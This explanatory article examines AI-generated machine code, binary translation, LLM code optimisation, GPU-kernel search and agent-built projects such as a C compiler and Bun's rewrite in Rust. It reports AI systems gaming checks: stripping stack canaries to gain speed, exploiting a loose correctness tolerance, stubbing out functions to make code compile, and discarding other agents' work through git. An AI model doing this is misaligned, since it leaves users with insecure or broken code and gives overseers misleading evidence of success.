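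Fang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 study its own debugging attempts and write itself a better prompt. On 25 programs held back for testing, correct answers rose from 11 to 16. After two further rounds of optimisation, 14 of the 16 were faster than Clang's versions. On AArch64, correct answers rose from 9 to 18 of 25 (72%) in the detailed results, but the paper's abstract gives 58%. With only 25 programs, a gain of a few could easily be luck. Still, the learned prompt also helped on a separate set of ordinary C functions, which makes a real improvement more likely.

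Nobody appears to have rerun either benchmark on the models of late 2026. In the old results, GPT-4o produced 3 correct programs, and DeepSeek-R1, which came out eight months later, produced 69. Given how well Claude Opus 5.5 handles raw bits, current models would almost certainly produce many more than 69, but any specific number would be a guess.

Splitting up the work also helps. In *LEGO-Compiler* (2025), a model translates a program in small, self-contained blocks and corrects its own errors. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the method's accuracy at over 99% on three kinds of processor for unoptimised code (-O0). The survey still calls compilation by language models preliminary, because the models do not outperform existing compilers.

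### From a description to bytes

All of these studies start with a program that somebody has already written. Musk imagines a user describing an outcome and receiving a binary, and hardly anyone has measured how well models do that. *ISA-Bench* (September 2026) notes that earlier work on generating assembly-like programs mostly pitted programs against each other or translated existing ones. The benchmark asks models to write programs in unfamiliar assembly-like languages, each with its own virtual machine. This is a sensible way to test whether the skill is general, because a model can't rely on having seen millions of lines of x86 assembly in training.

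llmtobinary's *an AI writes the machine code* presents a public demonstration website where a visitor describes a program and a model writes the machine code byte by byte, without source code or a compiler. The site's preview picture shows a platform game made this way.

However, the bytes are for ANMA-1, a virtual processor that its makers designed for AI to program. They were free to avoid the awkward encodings of real chips. An ANMA-1 program runs in a simulation in the visitor's browser, so the computer's own processor still needs other software to run the model's bytes. The home page also gives no success rates. The demonstration illustrates the idea, but it is weak evidence that a model could do the same for x86-64.

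### How a static binary translator works

Ghosh's forecast concerns binary translation, which existing tools do in two main ways. A dynamic translator, such as the emulator QEMU, converts each piece of the program while the program runs. This makes it dependable, because it can translate whatever code the program reaches, but translating takes time on every run. A static translator converts the whole file in advance and produces an ordinary executable for the new processor.

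Static translation is difficult because compilation discards information. For example, the number 4,198,400 in an x86-64 file might be a quantity that the program calculates with or the address of a function. The translated instructions take up a different amount of space, so functions move to new addresses. The translator must update the number only if it is an address, but the file doesn't record which it is. A program may also calculate the destination of a jump as it runs, and the translator can't always work out the possible destinations beforehand.

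Even with perfect information about addresses, somebody has to write a rule for translating every instruction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Translation at Runtime*, had a language model do most of this. They presented their system, LLMSBT, at a conference in April 2026 and posted the paper online in October. It translates x86-64 programs to AArch64 in several steps:

1. An existing tool disassembles the program and marks which numbers are addresses.
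2. LLMSBT cuts the assembly into very short snippets without branches and looks for a stored rule that fits each one.
3. If there is no rule, GPT-4 explains what the snippet does and then translates it into Arm assembly, with similar correct translations in the prompt as examples.
4. An equivalence check compares the translation with the original. If they differ, GPT-4 receives the details and tries again, up to five times.
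5. LLMSBT replaces the specific registers and constants in a successful translation with placeholders and stores it as a new rule.
6. It joins the translated snippets together, adds code to handle differences in how the two processors call functions, and passes the result to an assembler.

GPT-4 therefore helps write a set of translation rules rather than translating each program from start to finish. As the rules accumulate, the system needs the model less often. This gives users much of the predictability of a conventional translator. It also avoids the problem of long programs, because 95% of the rules cover three x86-64 instructions or fewer. *Guaranteed Guess* (2025), an earlier language-model translator from x86 to Arm, relied on tests instead, hence the phrase "testing guarantees" in its full title.

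### What the translator achieved

Liu and colleagues collected 3,149 rules for less than $130 and wrote another 68 by hand where GPT-4 failed. They translated 23 C programs, including compression tools, an image encoder and a library for reading data files, and compared them with versions compiled directly for Arm. The translated programs took between 1.03 and 1.86 times as long to run as the compiled versions, with a median of 1.24. QEMU took between 3 and 34 times as long and failed on one program. McSema, an older static translator, failed on 11.

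The averages exaggerate LLMSBT's lead over ExaGear, a commercial dynamic translator from Huawei. ExaGear took more than 40 times as long as native code on several programs, but these were short jobs that started repeatedly, and it had to redo the translation each time. ExaGear was faster than LLMSBT on five of the 23 programs. Several of these were long-running, which gives a dynamic translator a chance to make up for the time it spends translating at the start.

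A 24% slowdown would be acceptable for many old applications, and a current model would probably need less help with the rules than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. So the performance half of Ghosh's forecast looks quite achievable.

Coverage is a bigger problem. LLMSBT handles ordinary single-threaded C applications. It excludes C++ programs and an older set of x86 floating-point instructions. Programs with several threads are difficult because x86 and Arm differ in the order in which one thread's changes to memory can become visible to another. A translation can be correct for each snippet and still fail when two threads interact. The rules cover 148 distinct x86-64 instructions, which is enough for the test programs but far from the whole instruction set.

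The proof of correctness is also partial, because the equivalence check covers only the snippets. Liu and colleagues judge complete programs by running test cases. In arguing that correct snippets add up to a correct program, they assume that the disassembly is right, no hidden dependencies exist between snippets, and calls to outside libraries work as expected. Better language models alone would not remove the need for these assumptions, although agents might help engineers build tools that do.

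### Translating longer pieces at once

Whole programs are much harder for a model than snippets of three instructions. Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation*, trained a model called IRIS-14B to convert GCC's IR into LLVM's. As in translation between instruction sets, the model must preserve the program's meaning while moving it into a notation with different rules. Engineers have written such converters by hand, but development of the last major one, DragonEgg, ended in 2013 because keeping up with changes in both compilers was too much work.

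IRIS-14B translated solutions to competitive programming problems, which average 57 lines of C, and 63% of its translations passed all the tests. The next best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 19%, and the model IRIS-14B was developed from scored close to zero. The gap was much smaller on functions of about 20 lines from real projects, at 79% against 73%. Training on the exact notation helped most with the longer programs. However, Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues compared IRIS-14B only with open models, and a stronger commercial model might not need special training.

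LLM Compiler, which Meta trained on LLVM IR and assembly, produced output that compiled 81% of the time on the longer programs, but less than 1% of its translations passed the tests. It had learned to write valid IR without preserving what the program did, a failure that would be dangerous in a binary translator.

Structs, which group several values in memory in C, caused the most trouble. Programs with structs failed almost 35 percentage points more often than programs without them. The model has to state the position of each value in LLVM's IR, which GCC's IR leaves implicit. Structs are very common in operating systems and large applications, so a translator that handles them poorly is of limited use.

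### Why Google recompiled instead

Google made about 30,000 software packages run on Arm as well as x86 without using binary translation, according to *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025). Even a perfect binary translator would have been of little use, because Google had the source code and recompiling lets the compiler optimise fully for the new processor. The engineers regard translators as a temporary bridge and mention that Apple will start to phase out its Rosetta translator in 2027.

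Adapting the code to Arm was not the hard part, although Google had expected it to be. Of 38,156 recorded changes, 378 adapted program code, and only 74 of those dealt with assembly or other processor-specific instructions. About 84% of the changes updated files that tell Google's systems how to build, test and release a program. Many were a single line, and automatic scripts produced most of them.

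Christopher and colleagues also built an AI agent to repair programs that failed to build or failed their tests on Arm. To evaluate it, they undid 245 past fixes and checked whether the agent could restore a working program, which it did in 30% of cases. The agent used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, so newer models would probably do better. The researchers caution that some repairs may have passed the tests without being correct. Fast vector code remained one of the hardest areas because it requires searching for good instructions as well as getting the program to run.

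Google's experience suggests that AI could make instruction sets matter less without translating any binaries. An agent could fix the source and build files, and an ordinary compiler could then produce the machine code. This would have the commercial result that Ghosh expects, but it would make compilers more important.

That option isn't available to anyone without the source code, such as a company that depends on an old accounting package whose supplier no longer exists. Such a company would still need a binary translator, but commercial desktop software often uses C++ and multiple threads, and LLMSBT can't yet translate programs that use either.

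## Whether replacing the compiler would pay

Musk's main argument for removing the compiler is speed. According to engrlog, he also endorsed a post that called direct generation "the most energy-efficient approach to computing". AI systems often find faster code than compilers produce. But most of the gains are in short routines, and the AI usually starts from a compiler's output or passes its work to a compiler afterward.

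### Where compilers leave speed unused

A compiler optimises a program by applying rules that replace patterns in the code with more efficient ones. Before applying some of these rules, it estimates the gain with a cost model, which has to suit a wide range of programs and is sometimes wrong. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that multiplies by 7. Shifting a binary number three places left multiplies it by 8, so a processor can shift the number and subtract the original, which may be faster than multiplying. LLVM has a rule for this but didn't apply it, even at -O3. A language model made the change, which raised the program's speed from 1.06 to 1.16 times that of the ordinary compiled version.

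Compilers also try few alternatives, because programmers expect a result in seconds or minutes. The order of optimisations matters, because one can create or destroy the opportunity for another. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders for 50 optimisations, and a compiler normally uses one fixed order. Programs called superoptimisers search much more widely for the fastest instructions that do a given job. Before language models, they mostly handled sequences of at most 15 instructions without loops, according to *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025).

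The largest gains come from understanding what a program is for. In an example from Mikek and colleagues, a program counts all the 1s in the binary forms of the numbers from 1 to *k*. An obvious solution uses two loops, one to go through the numbers and one to check each bit, and takes about 19 million steps when *k* is a million. But the 1s follow a pattern. Among the numbers from 0 to 7, for instance, each of the three binary digits is 1 exactly half the time, so the total is 3 × 4 = 12. A language model used this pattern to rewrite the program so that it needs about 20 steps for a million numbers. The compiler has no rule for recognising what the two loops compute, so it can only make them run faster.

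Finally, a compiler has to preserve details that the programmer may not care about. The order of additions can change a rounded result, so GCC at -O3 won't rearrange a long sum of floating-point numbers to add several at once unless the programmer permits it with another option. This is true even in an image filter, where nobody would notice a difference in the last decimal place.

### How a model searches for faster code

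Language models can exploit all of these openings, but they make many mistakes, so researchers put the model in a loop that checks every attempt. In *AutoKernel* (2026), a system for speeding up routines on graphics processors, the agent edits one file. A test program then runs the new version through five stages of correctness checks and measures its speed. The system keeps the change, reverses it or moves on to another routine. Most attempts can fail harmlessly because the system keeps the last good version.

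The same measurements can train a model through reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Wei and colleagues gave a rewritten program a score of zero if it failed any test. Otherwise the score was the old running time divided by the new one, so cutting the time from 10 milliseconds to 8 earned 1.25.

This method selects for code that passes the tests and runs fast. If the tests don't cover something important, such as protection against attackers, the search may remove it to make the code faster.

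### Faster assembly

The best-known early success was AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. It built sorting routines one assembly instruction at a time and earned rewards for correct output and speed. Compared with the routines in LLVM's C++ library, its versions were up to 70% faster at sorting five numbers but only about 1.7% faster at sorting more than 250,000. The researchers checked each candidate by comparing its output with the expected result. Five different numbers can arrive in only 120 orders, so tests of a routine this small can cover every case. The researchers then rewrote the discoveries in C++ for LLVM's library, so ordinary programs now benefit from them through a compiler.

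Wei and colleagues tested models on complete programs rather than single routines. The programs were solutions to programming-contest problems, averaging 22 lines of C, and the models were given both the C and the assembly that GCC produced at -O3 to rewrite. They trained their own model, SuperCoder, on 7,872 such programs. On 200 others, 95% of its rewrites passed all the tests, and the programs ran on average 1.46 times as fast as GCC's versions, counting a failed or slower rewrite as no change. Letting the model try eight times and keeping the best attempt raised the average speedup to 1.93. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without special training, passed the tests on only 51.5% of the programs but still averaged a speedup of 1.43.

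However, some of this speed was already available from the compiler. In one example, Claude Opus 4 replaced a bit-counting loop with a single instruction, `popcnt`. With -O3 alone, GCC generates code that can run on every x86-64 processor, and the oldest ones don't have that instruction. A programmer who only needs to support newer chips can tell GCC to target them, which allows it to use `popcnt`.

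Other gains came from removing stack canaries, a safety feature. A canary is a value that the program places in memory and checks before a function returns, to detect whether an attacker has overwritten the return address. Claude Opus 4 removed canaries in roughly a quarter of the programs it changed successfully. Each program had about nine tests, all with ordinary inputs, so the tests could not detect the removal. A programmer can also tell GCC to leave canaries out, but that is a deliberate choice.

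SuperCoder also needed the output of the compiler it was beating. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C source, none of the programs it produced would assemble. Newer models can do better without that output. DeepSeek-R1 beat Clang on 22% of Fang and colleagues' programs, but it got more than half of the programs wrong.

Alexey Fateev, a human programmer, wrote a larger program in x86-64 assembly, a 24-kilobyte operating system that does nothing but run a small language model. Tyson (2026), in *AI enthusiast deletes Linux for a 24KB pure assembly OS*, reports that it is up to 54% faster than llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models. Most of the improvement doesn't require removing Linux, according to TechRadar's *Developer 'deletes Linux' to make AI run up to 54% faster* (2026). So assembly can be worth using for a whole program if the program is small and has a single purpose.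 Llama.cpp supports many models and many kinds of hardware, which may account for some of its extra running time.

### Letting the compiler do its share

Mikek and colleagues built ACCLAIM, a system in which a language model works with the compiler. It has separate agents for rewriting C source, LLVM's intermediate representation and assembly. Another agent decides which of them to call and when to run each part of the compiler. This agent can also start again from the source. In the bit-counting example, a model working on the intermediate representation replaced the inner loop with a bit-counting operation. LLVM then made the program process several numbers at once, an opportunity the model had missed.

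The researchers tested 100 contest programs against Clang at -O3, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They first excluded problems whose solutions all ran at similar speeds, so the sample favours programs with room for improvement.

| What the agents could rewrite | Average speed (Clang -O3 = 1) | Median speed |
|---|---|---|
| Source, intermediate representation and assembly | 1.25 | 1.10 |
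| Source only | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Intermediate representation only | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Assembly only | 1.03 | 1.01 |

The top average depends heavily on one path-finding program that became 1,384 times faster, mainly through changes to its source. Without that program, the average would be about 1.16, slightly below the result for changing the source alone. Working on assembly alone added 3%. Nearly all the benefit in this experiment came from better source code, which the compiler translated as usual.

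That 3% is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' much larger gains. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.22 in their tests. The two studies used different compilers, machines and test inputs, and averaged their results differently. Mikek and colleagues also timed programs on inputs of widely varying sizes, where a better method matters more than a better choice of instructions.

ACCLAIM relied on tests too, with 15 generated inputs for each check. Only about half of the individual rewrites passed. It is safer to let the model choose among the compiler's own optimisations. *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of 159 papers, calls this using the model as a selector. The compiler still makes every change, so a mistaken choice produces slow code rather than wrong code. But the model can't discover optimisations the compiler lacks. The survey describes systems that combine compilers and models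 as the most promising direction.

### Routines for graphics processors

Much of the recent work concerns GPU kernels, the routines that do the heavy calculation in AI systems. AI companies have a strong incentive to speed these up, and experts already spend months on the most important ones. The models' code is therefore often compared with the best human-written code, a harder standard than a compiler's output. But the models usually write in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, or in Triton, which resembles Python, and both still need a compiler.

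Attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others, has become the standard challenge. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one version of the widely used FlashAttention routine 32% faster by having language models repeatedly modify the best programs found so far. It worked on code a compiler had already generated. The researchers tested candidates on random inputs, and experts then checked the final version.

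*AVO* (2026) replaced AlphaEvolve's fixed procedure with an agent that plans its own experiments, and compared the resulting code with FlashAttention-4 and Nvidia's own attention routine. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Ask, Don't Equip* that the agent explored more than 500 ideas in seven days, kept 40 versions, and beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5%.

Oliaro and colleagues then used an agent called KernelSeek to write routines that, averaged over many settings, ran 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on one generation of Nvidia chips and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on the next. On settings taken from real production use, they ran 1.10 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. The researchers compared every candidate's output with that of the original routine and with a more precise calculation, in up to 182 scenarios. They also required candidates to meet the goal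 in every scenario, because an agent could otherwise raise the average by improving only the easy ones.

KernelSeek still needed people, who sent it 162 messages, typically a sentence or two long. About a third were questions, such as whether a rival routine was really faster or just started sooner. A fully automatic agent that Oliaro and colleagues had built earlier, with more tools and documentation, got stuck at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), which tested five models on 26 GPU tasks, expert advice on design raised the share of correct routines from 93.1% to 98.5% and a speed score from 1.46 to 1.95. Current models can evidently write most of this code, but choosing what to try next is harder for them.

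Some GPU studies compare AI with a compiler. CUDA Agent is a system trained by reinforcement learning. *AutoKernel* reports that it beat the compiler in PyTorch, a common library for building AI models, on every task in the two easier levels of the KernelBench benchmark and on 92% of the hardest level. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, got more modest results from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without such training. It wrote correct routines for 91% of 56 easy KernelBench problems, but only 22 were faster than the best of several baselines, typically by a factor of 1.24.

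They also found a serious weakness in KernelBench's correctness check, which accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the right one. One task turns each row of 393,216 numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The correct values are only a few millionths, so an answer of all zeros passes. One AI-written routine appeared to be 283 times faster than the baseline because it had filled in just 0.3% of its output. Another, which divided the rows into pieces and got every total wrong, was the researchers' best result for two days. GPU calculations need some tolerance for rounding, but any speed record that relies on this check is worth rechecking.

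### From a faster routine to a faster program

A routine can become much faster without making much difference to the program that uses it. If the routine takes a share *s* of the running time and becomes *σ* times as fast, the program saves *s* × (1 − 1/*σ*) of its time. Doubling the speed of a routine that takes 20% of the time therefore saves 10%, and no speedup of that routine could save more than 20%.

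Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares in seven AI workloads. When a language model with 70 billion parameters answered requests, it spent about 86% of its time in expertly tuned library routines, which the researchers assumed AI could not improve. Only 9% went to routines that GPT-5.6 might speed up, and they projected a total saving of 1.3%. That projection may be generous, because it uses the success rate and speedup from a different kind of program. With the figures from KernelBench, the saving would be well under 1%. In a system for recommending products or videos, the share that GPT-5.6 might speed up was 58%, and the projected saving was 8.6%.

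KernelSeek's results show that the tuned routines can also be improved. For this model, making attention 1.46 times as fast would save only about 1% of the time, because four matrix-multiplication routines took 83%, which leaves at most about 3% for attention. With longer texts, attention takes a larger share and the saving would grow. Speeding up matrix multiplication could save more. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one such routine by 23%, which shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%.

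One percent of the cost of training a leading AI model is a lot of money, but saving that much is far from the large, general gain in efficiency that Musk described. Google also achieved the saving without giving up compilers or source code.

### When the search pays for itself

Whether such a search is worthwhile depends mainly on how much the program runs. Suppose the search costs *C* dollars, a machine costs *r* dollars an hour, and the new code saves a share *g* of the running time. The search pays for itself once the program has done work that would have taken the original code *C* / (*r* × *g*) hours.

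A realistic value of *C* is $660, the cost of the model calls made in 62 hours by the automatic agent that Oliaro and colleagues abandoned. A much bigger effort, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), used about 1.9 billion tokens to produce a set of GPU routines without any handwritten CUDA. At $5 per million tokens, the price engrlog gives for input to Claude Opus 4.6, those tokens would cost about $9,500. (Output costs five times as much, but agents mostly reread earlier text, often at a discount.) The table assumes a GPU that costs $2 an hour and the savings that Agarwal and colleagues projected.

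| Cost of the search | Program | Time saved | Break-even on one GPU | Break-even on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $660 | Recommendation system | 8.6% | 5 months | 4 hours |
| $660 | Large language model | 1.3% | 3 years | 1 day |
| $9,500 | Recommendation system | 8.6% | 6 years | 2 days |
| $9,500 | Large language model | 1.3% | 41 years | 15 days |

A company with thousands of GPUs should clearly try this, even if most searches fail. A researcher with one GPU usually shouldn't, because a new generation of chips would arrive before the search paid for itself. The true costs are higher than the table shows, because it leaves out staff time and the GPUs used for testing.

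The same method can test the claim about energy. Suppose a model writes a one-megabyte program directly as machine code and needs only one token per byte. At 4 joules per token, a measurement that engrlog cites for an older model, this takes 4 million joules, or about 1.1 kilowatt-hours. Suppose the program then saves 10% of the running time on a computer that draws 40 watts. It saves 4 joules per second, so it recovers the energy used to write it after a million seconds of use, which is 278 hours for one person or one second each for a million people.

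So the energy argument against Musk is weaker than engrlog suggests, at least for popular software that rarely changes. But the calculation favors Musk. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an average of 1,363 tokens for edits that would have changed at most 49 bytes after recompiling, or at least 28 tokens per byte. At that rate, a one-megabyte program would cost around $700 at Claude Opus 4.6's output price, while engrlog estimates that compiling the whole Linux kernel costs less than a dollar. Developers of an active project may also rebuild it dozens of times a day, and every version from a model would need a thorough new check.

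It makes more sense to find the few routines that take most of the running time, have a model search for faster versions of those, and compile the rest. Developers of video encoders have long done something similar with handwritten assembly.

### The case for dropping source code

There may be reasons besides speed to abandon readable code. In the essay that MIT CSAIL published, Shavit compares programming with chess and Go. Programs for these games first imitated human play. Once they trained by playing millions of games against themselves, they found moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects code to become similarly hard to explain as models learn to optimise rather than imitate. People would then study programs by testing them, much as physicists study nature.

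SuperCoder's training fits this prediction, since its score rewarded speed and not clarity. But most software, unlike chess, has no complete rules or undisputed winner to base a score on. The missing stack canaries and the output full of zeros show what can happen when an optimiser works with an incomplete score. Readable code gives people a chance to notice an omission they hadn't thought to test for.

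Shavit answers that AI tools will check the code, and that the AI that wrote it can always explain or change it later. People already rely on colleagues' programs without reading them. The argument is reasonable and gets stronger as models improve, but it assumes that the checking tools don't miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Shavit's prediction is also about readability rather than compilers, since models could write source code that no human understands and still have a compiler translate it.

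Mark Lippett, the head of the chip company XMOS, makes a different argument in the company's *The Instruction Set Is Dead, long live the ISA*. He argues that instruction sets became so important because software was expensive to write and to move. If AI can generate a program from a description, a company could keep the description, treat the source code as disposable, and generate the program again for each new chip.

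Lippett discloses that XMOS sells chips designed for this way of working, and he accepts that the approach isn't ready for software that controls machines in real time. He also points out that plain language is ambiguous, so every generated program needs strict validation. This ambiguity weakens the case for dropping source code, because two programs can both fit a description and still round amounts or handle a missing date differently, and customers may depend on the old behaviour. A description detailed enough to settle all such cases would be close to source code. Falling porting costs help whether or not developers keep source code, because AI can also adapt existing source to a new chip, as Google's agent did in some cases.

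### The case for keeping it

The most obvious advantage of source code is portability. One C program can be recompiled to run on x86-64, Arm and RISC-V. A model that writes machine code has to produce and check a separate program for each.

Source also makes repair easier. Engrlog points out that programmers use version-control tools to see which lines changed, who changed them and why. Machine code is much harder to compare, because one added instruction can alter many addresses. A more readable form also helped the models in Chacón Sartori's experiment, where even the weaker ones did better with a disassembler listing than with raw bits. Source might still become less important for repair if a good model could explain the difference between two binaries.

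Readable code also helps auditors. Willison, for example, found the old upload code in Grok Build through its readable names. AI will make machine code easier to analyse, but for attackers as well as defenders.

Longer code is harder for models as well as people. In Wei and colleagues' collection, 22 lines of C became about 130 lines of assembly, so a model working on the assembly has about six times as many lines to read and chances to make a mistake. Training data also contains less assembly. According to Mikek and colleagues, assembly makes up 0.08% of The Stack, a large collection of code for training models, while C and C++ make up 13%. Developers could use compilers to generate more assembly for training, but the programs would be just as long.

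These practical advantages help explain why 20 researchers and industry leaders generally agreed in April 2026 that abstractions will continue to matter. They were discussing what computers will look like in 2035, at a San Francisco dinner hosted by Jeff Dean of Google and Dave Patterson, a pioneer of modern processor design. Their reason, according to Computer Architecture Today (2026), was that abstractions help AI systems reason and coordinate. An abstraction lets its user ignore the details underneath. For example, an agent that calls a function named `sort` doesn't have to work through hundreds of instructions to know what the function does. If dozens of agents work on one program, each needs to rely on the others' parts in this way.

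The participants thought that agents might develop abstractions among themselves that people can't understand, which is close to Shavit's prediction. But they also thought readable abstractions would still be needed so that people can supervise and intervene. This was the opinion of a small group, and the published summary contains no experiments, but the participants design the hardware and AI systems that Musk's plan would depend on.

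The programmer Glauber Costa, whom engrlog quotes, adds an economic objection. Costa argues that if AI became better at compiling than today's compilers, it would write a better compiler and use that from then on. Each discovery would then take tokens only once and speed up every program the compiler translates. AlphaDev's sorting routines already reach users in much the same way, through a library. The idea is still far from practice for complete compilers, since the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in early 2026 produced slower code than GCC does with optimisation switched off.

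## Compilers, kernels and runtimes written by AI agents

Anthropic's C compiler is one of the best-documented cases of AI agents building a large low-level program with little human help, though the code it produces is slow. Agents have since translated a widely used JavaScript runtime, rebuilt one of GitHub's products and written a small operating-system kernel. In all of these projects the models wrote Rust, and Rust's compiler turned it into machine code, so the results show how far agents can get in systems programming with the usual tools.

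### A C compiler for $20,000

The compiler began as a stress test in early 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write it from scratch, without internet access or any existing code except Rust's standard library. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust, and the model calls cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, Arm and RISC-V, as well as FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL. It passes about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

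Each agent worked in its own container with its own copy of the code. A loop started a new session whenever one ended, and no agent was in charge of the others. To claim a task, an agent added a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git rejected the later claim, and that agent chose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted its task file. A few agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiled programs run faster or writing documentation.

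Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests. Compilers suit parallel agents because their test suites contain hundreds of small, independent programs, so each agent could work on a different failing one. He also adapted the tests to the models' weaknesses. The tests printed only a few lines because long output fills the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Agents would spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, and the agents' combined samples covered the whole suite.

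This division of labour failed on the Linux kernel because compiling it is effectively one huge test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it broke, the script could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent work on a different bug. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

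The agents therefore relied on a finished compiler while writing their own. That is a sensible way to build another C compiler, but nobody writing the first compiler for a new language would have this help.

### What the compiler could not do

On x86, Linux includes 16-bit code for starting up in a mode that dates from the earliest PCs, and this code must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but the output was more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for this part. It doesn't need GCC for the Arm and RISC-V versions.

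The agents started on an assembler and a linker last, and both were still buggy when Carlini published his account, so he used GCC's for the demonstration. The agents may just have run out of time, but assemblers and linkers encode instructions and fill in addresses, and a model would have to do that work itself if people stopped using them.

The compiler's output also ran slower than GCC's at -O0. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

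Those limits were changing quickly, though. He had given the same project to earlier models, and Opus 4.5, released less than three months before, was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real program. A current model would very probably get further than Opus 4.6 did.

Lattner (2026), the creator of LLVM, reviewed the compiler about two weeks after Anthropic published its code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, he called it "a competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He considered this a real milestone because the agents kept a whole system coherent instead of writing isolated functions. But he found nothing new in the design. Some choices seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs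 unlike those in its test suite. The project's list of reported bugs appeared to confirm this.

Lattner also questions how independent the work was. The agents had no internet access, but their model had been trained on the code of GCC and LLVM, and in his view it effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. But few kinds of software have two excellent open-source examples and decades of textbooks, so the project's success is much better evidence that agents can rebuild familiar systems than that they can write a good compiler for an unfamiliar chip.

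### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, so its bugs affect many people. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, moved it to Rust in 11 days in May 2026 using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier. The account is good publicity for Sumner's employer, but it is unusually open about what went wrong.

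The old version of Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers decide when to release memory. A program that releases memory too early may later read or overwrite unrelated data, and one that never releases it uses more and more. Bun repeatedly had both bugs. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that release memory too early or twice, and adds most of the clean-up code automatically. Sumner had considered strict style rules for Zig instead, but decided that "compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide".

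One of the most ambitious uses of AI in low-level programming gave the compiler more to check, which is the opposite of what Musk expects. The extra checking makes sense for models as well as people, because a model that writes a thousand lines a minute needs an equally fast way to catch its mistakes.

Sumner chose to translate the code as literally as possible and improve it later. He first spent three hours with the model working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. They recorded the answers in a guide, which Gergely puts at about 600 lines in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Agents then examined the data structures to determine how long each piece of memory had to exist. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, agents translated the rest, with about 64 working at a time.

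For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that Bun passed memory to a library that would finish with it later, but Rust freed the memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code had still compiled, because Rust's compiler cannot check what an outside library does.

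None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of what to fix. They then ran Bun's tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on the new version. The Linux test suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On the eleventh day every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

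Sumner was the only engineer supervising all this, and his supervision mattered. Within minutes of starting, the agents were using git commands that discarded each other's work. Later, when told to make everything compile, some of them replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner read the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and when he found a problem, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

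### The bugs that got through

By early July, Sumner's team knew of 19 things that the translation had broken, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun uses assertions to check that something is true while the program runs. Zig always runs the code inside them, but the agents chose a type of Rust assertion that is left out of the build users receive. One assertion also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked for Bun's developers but sometimes failed for users.

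Another agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. The change also exposed an old indexing mistake carried over from Zig. Rust's stricter checks helped here by stopping the program with an error instead of letting it write past the end of a list.

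Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixed. Memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes in a test that built the same project 2,000 times, and common workloads ran 2% to 5% faster. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler suspends some of its checks. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on the new version, found it more reliable than the old one but thought the unsafe code still needed auditing.

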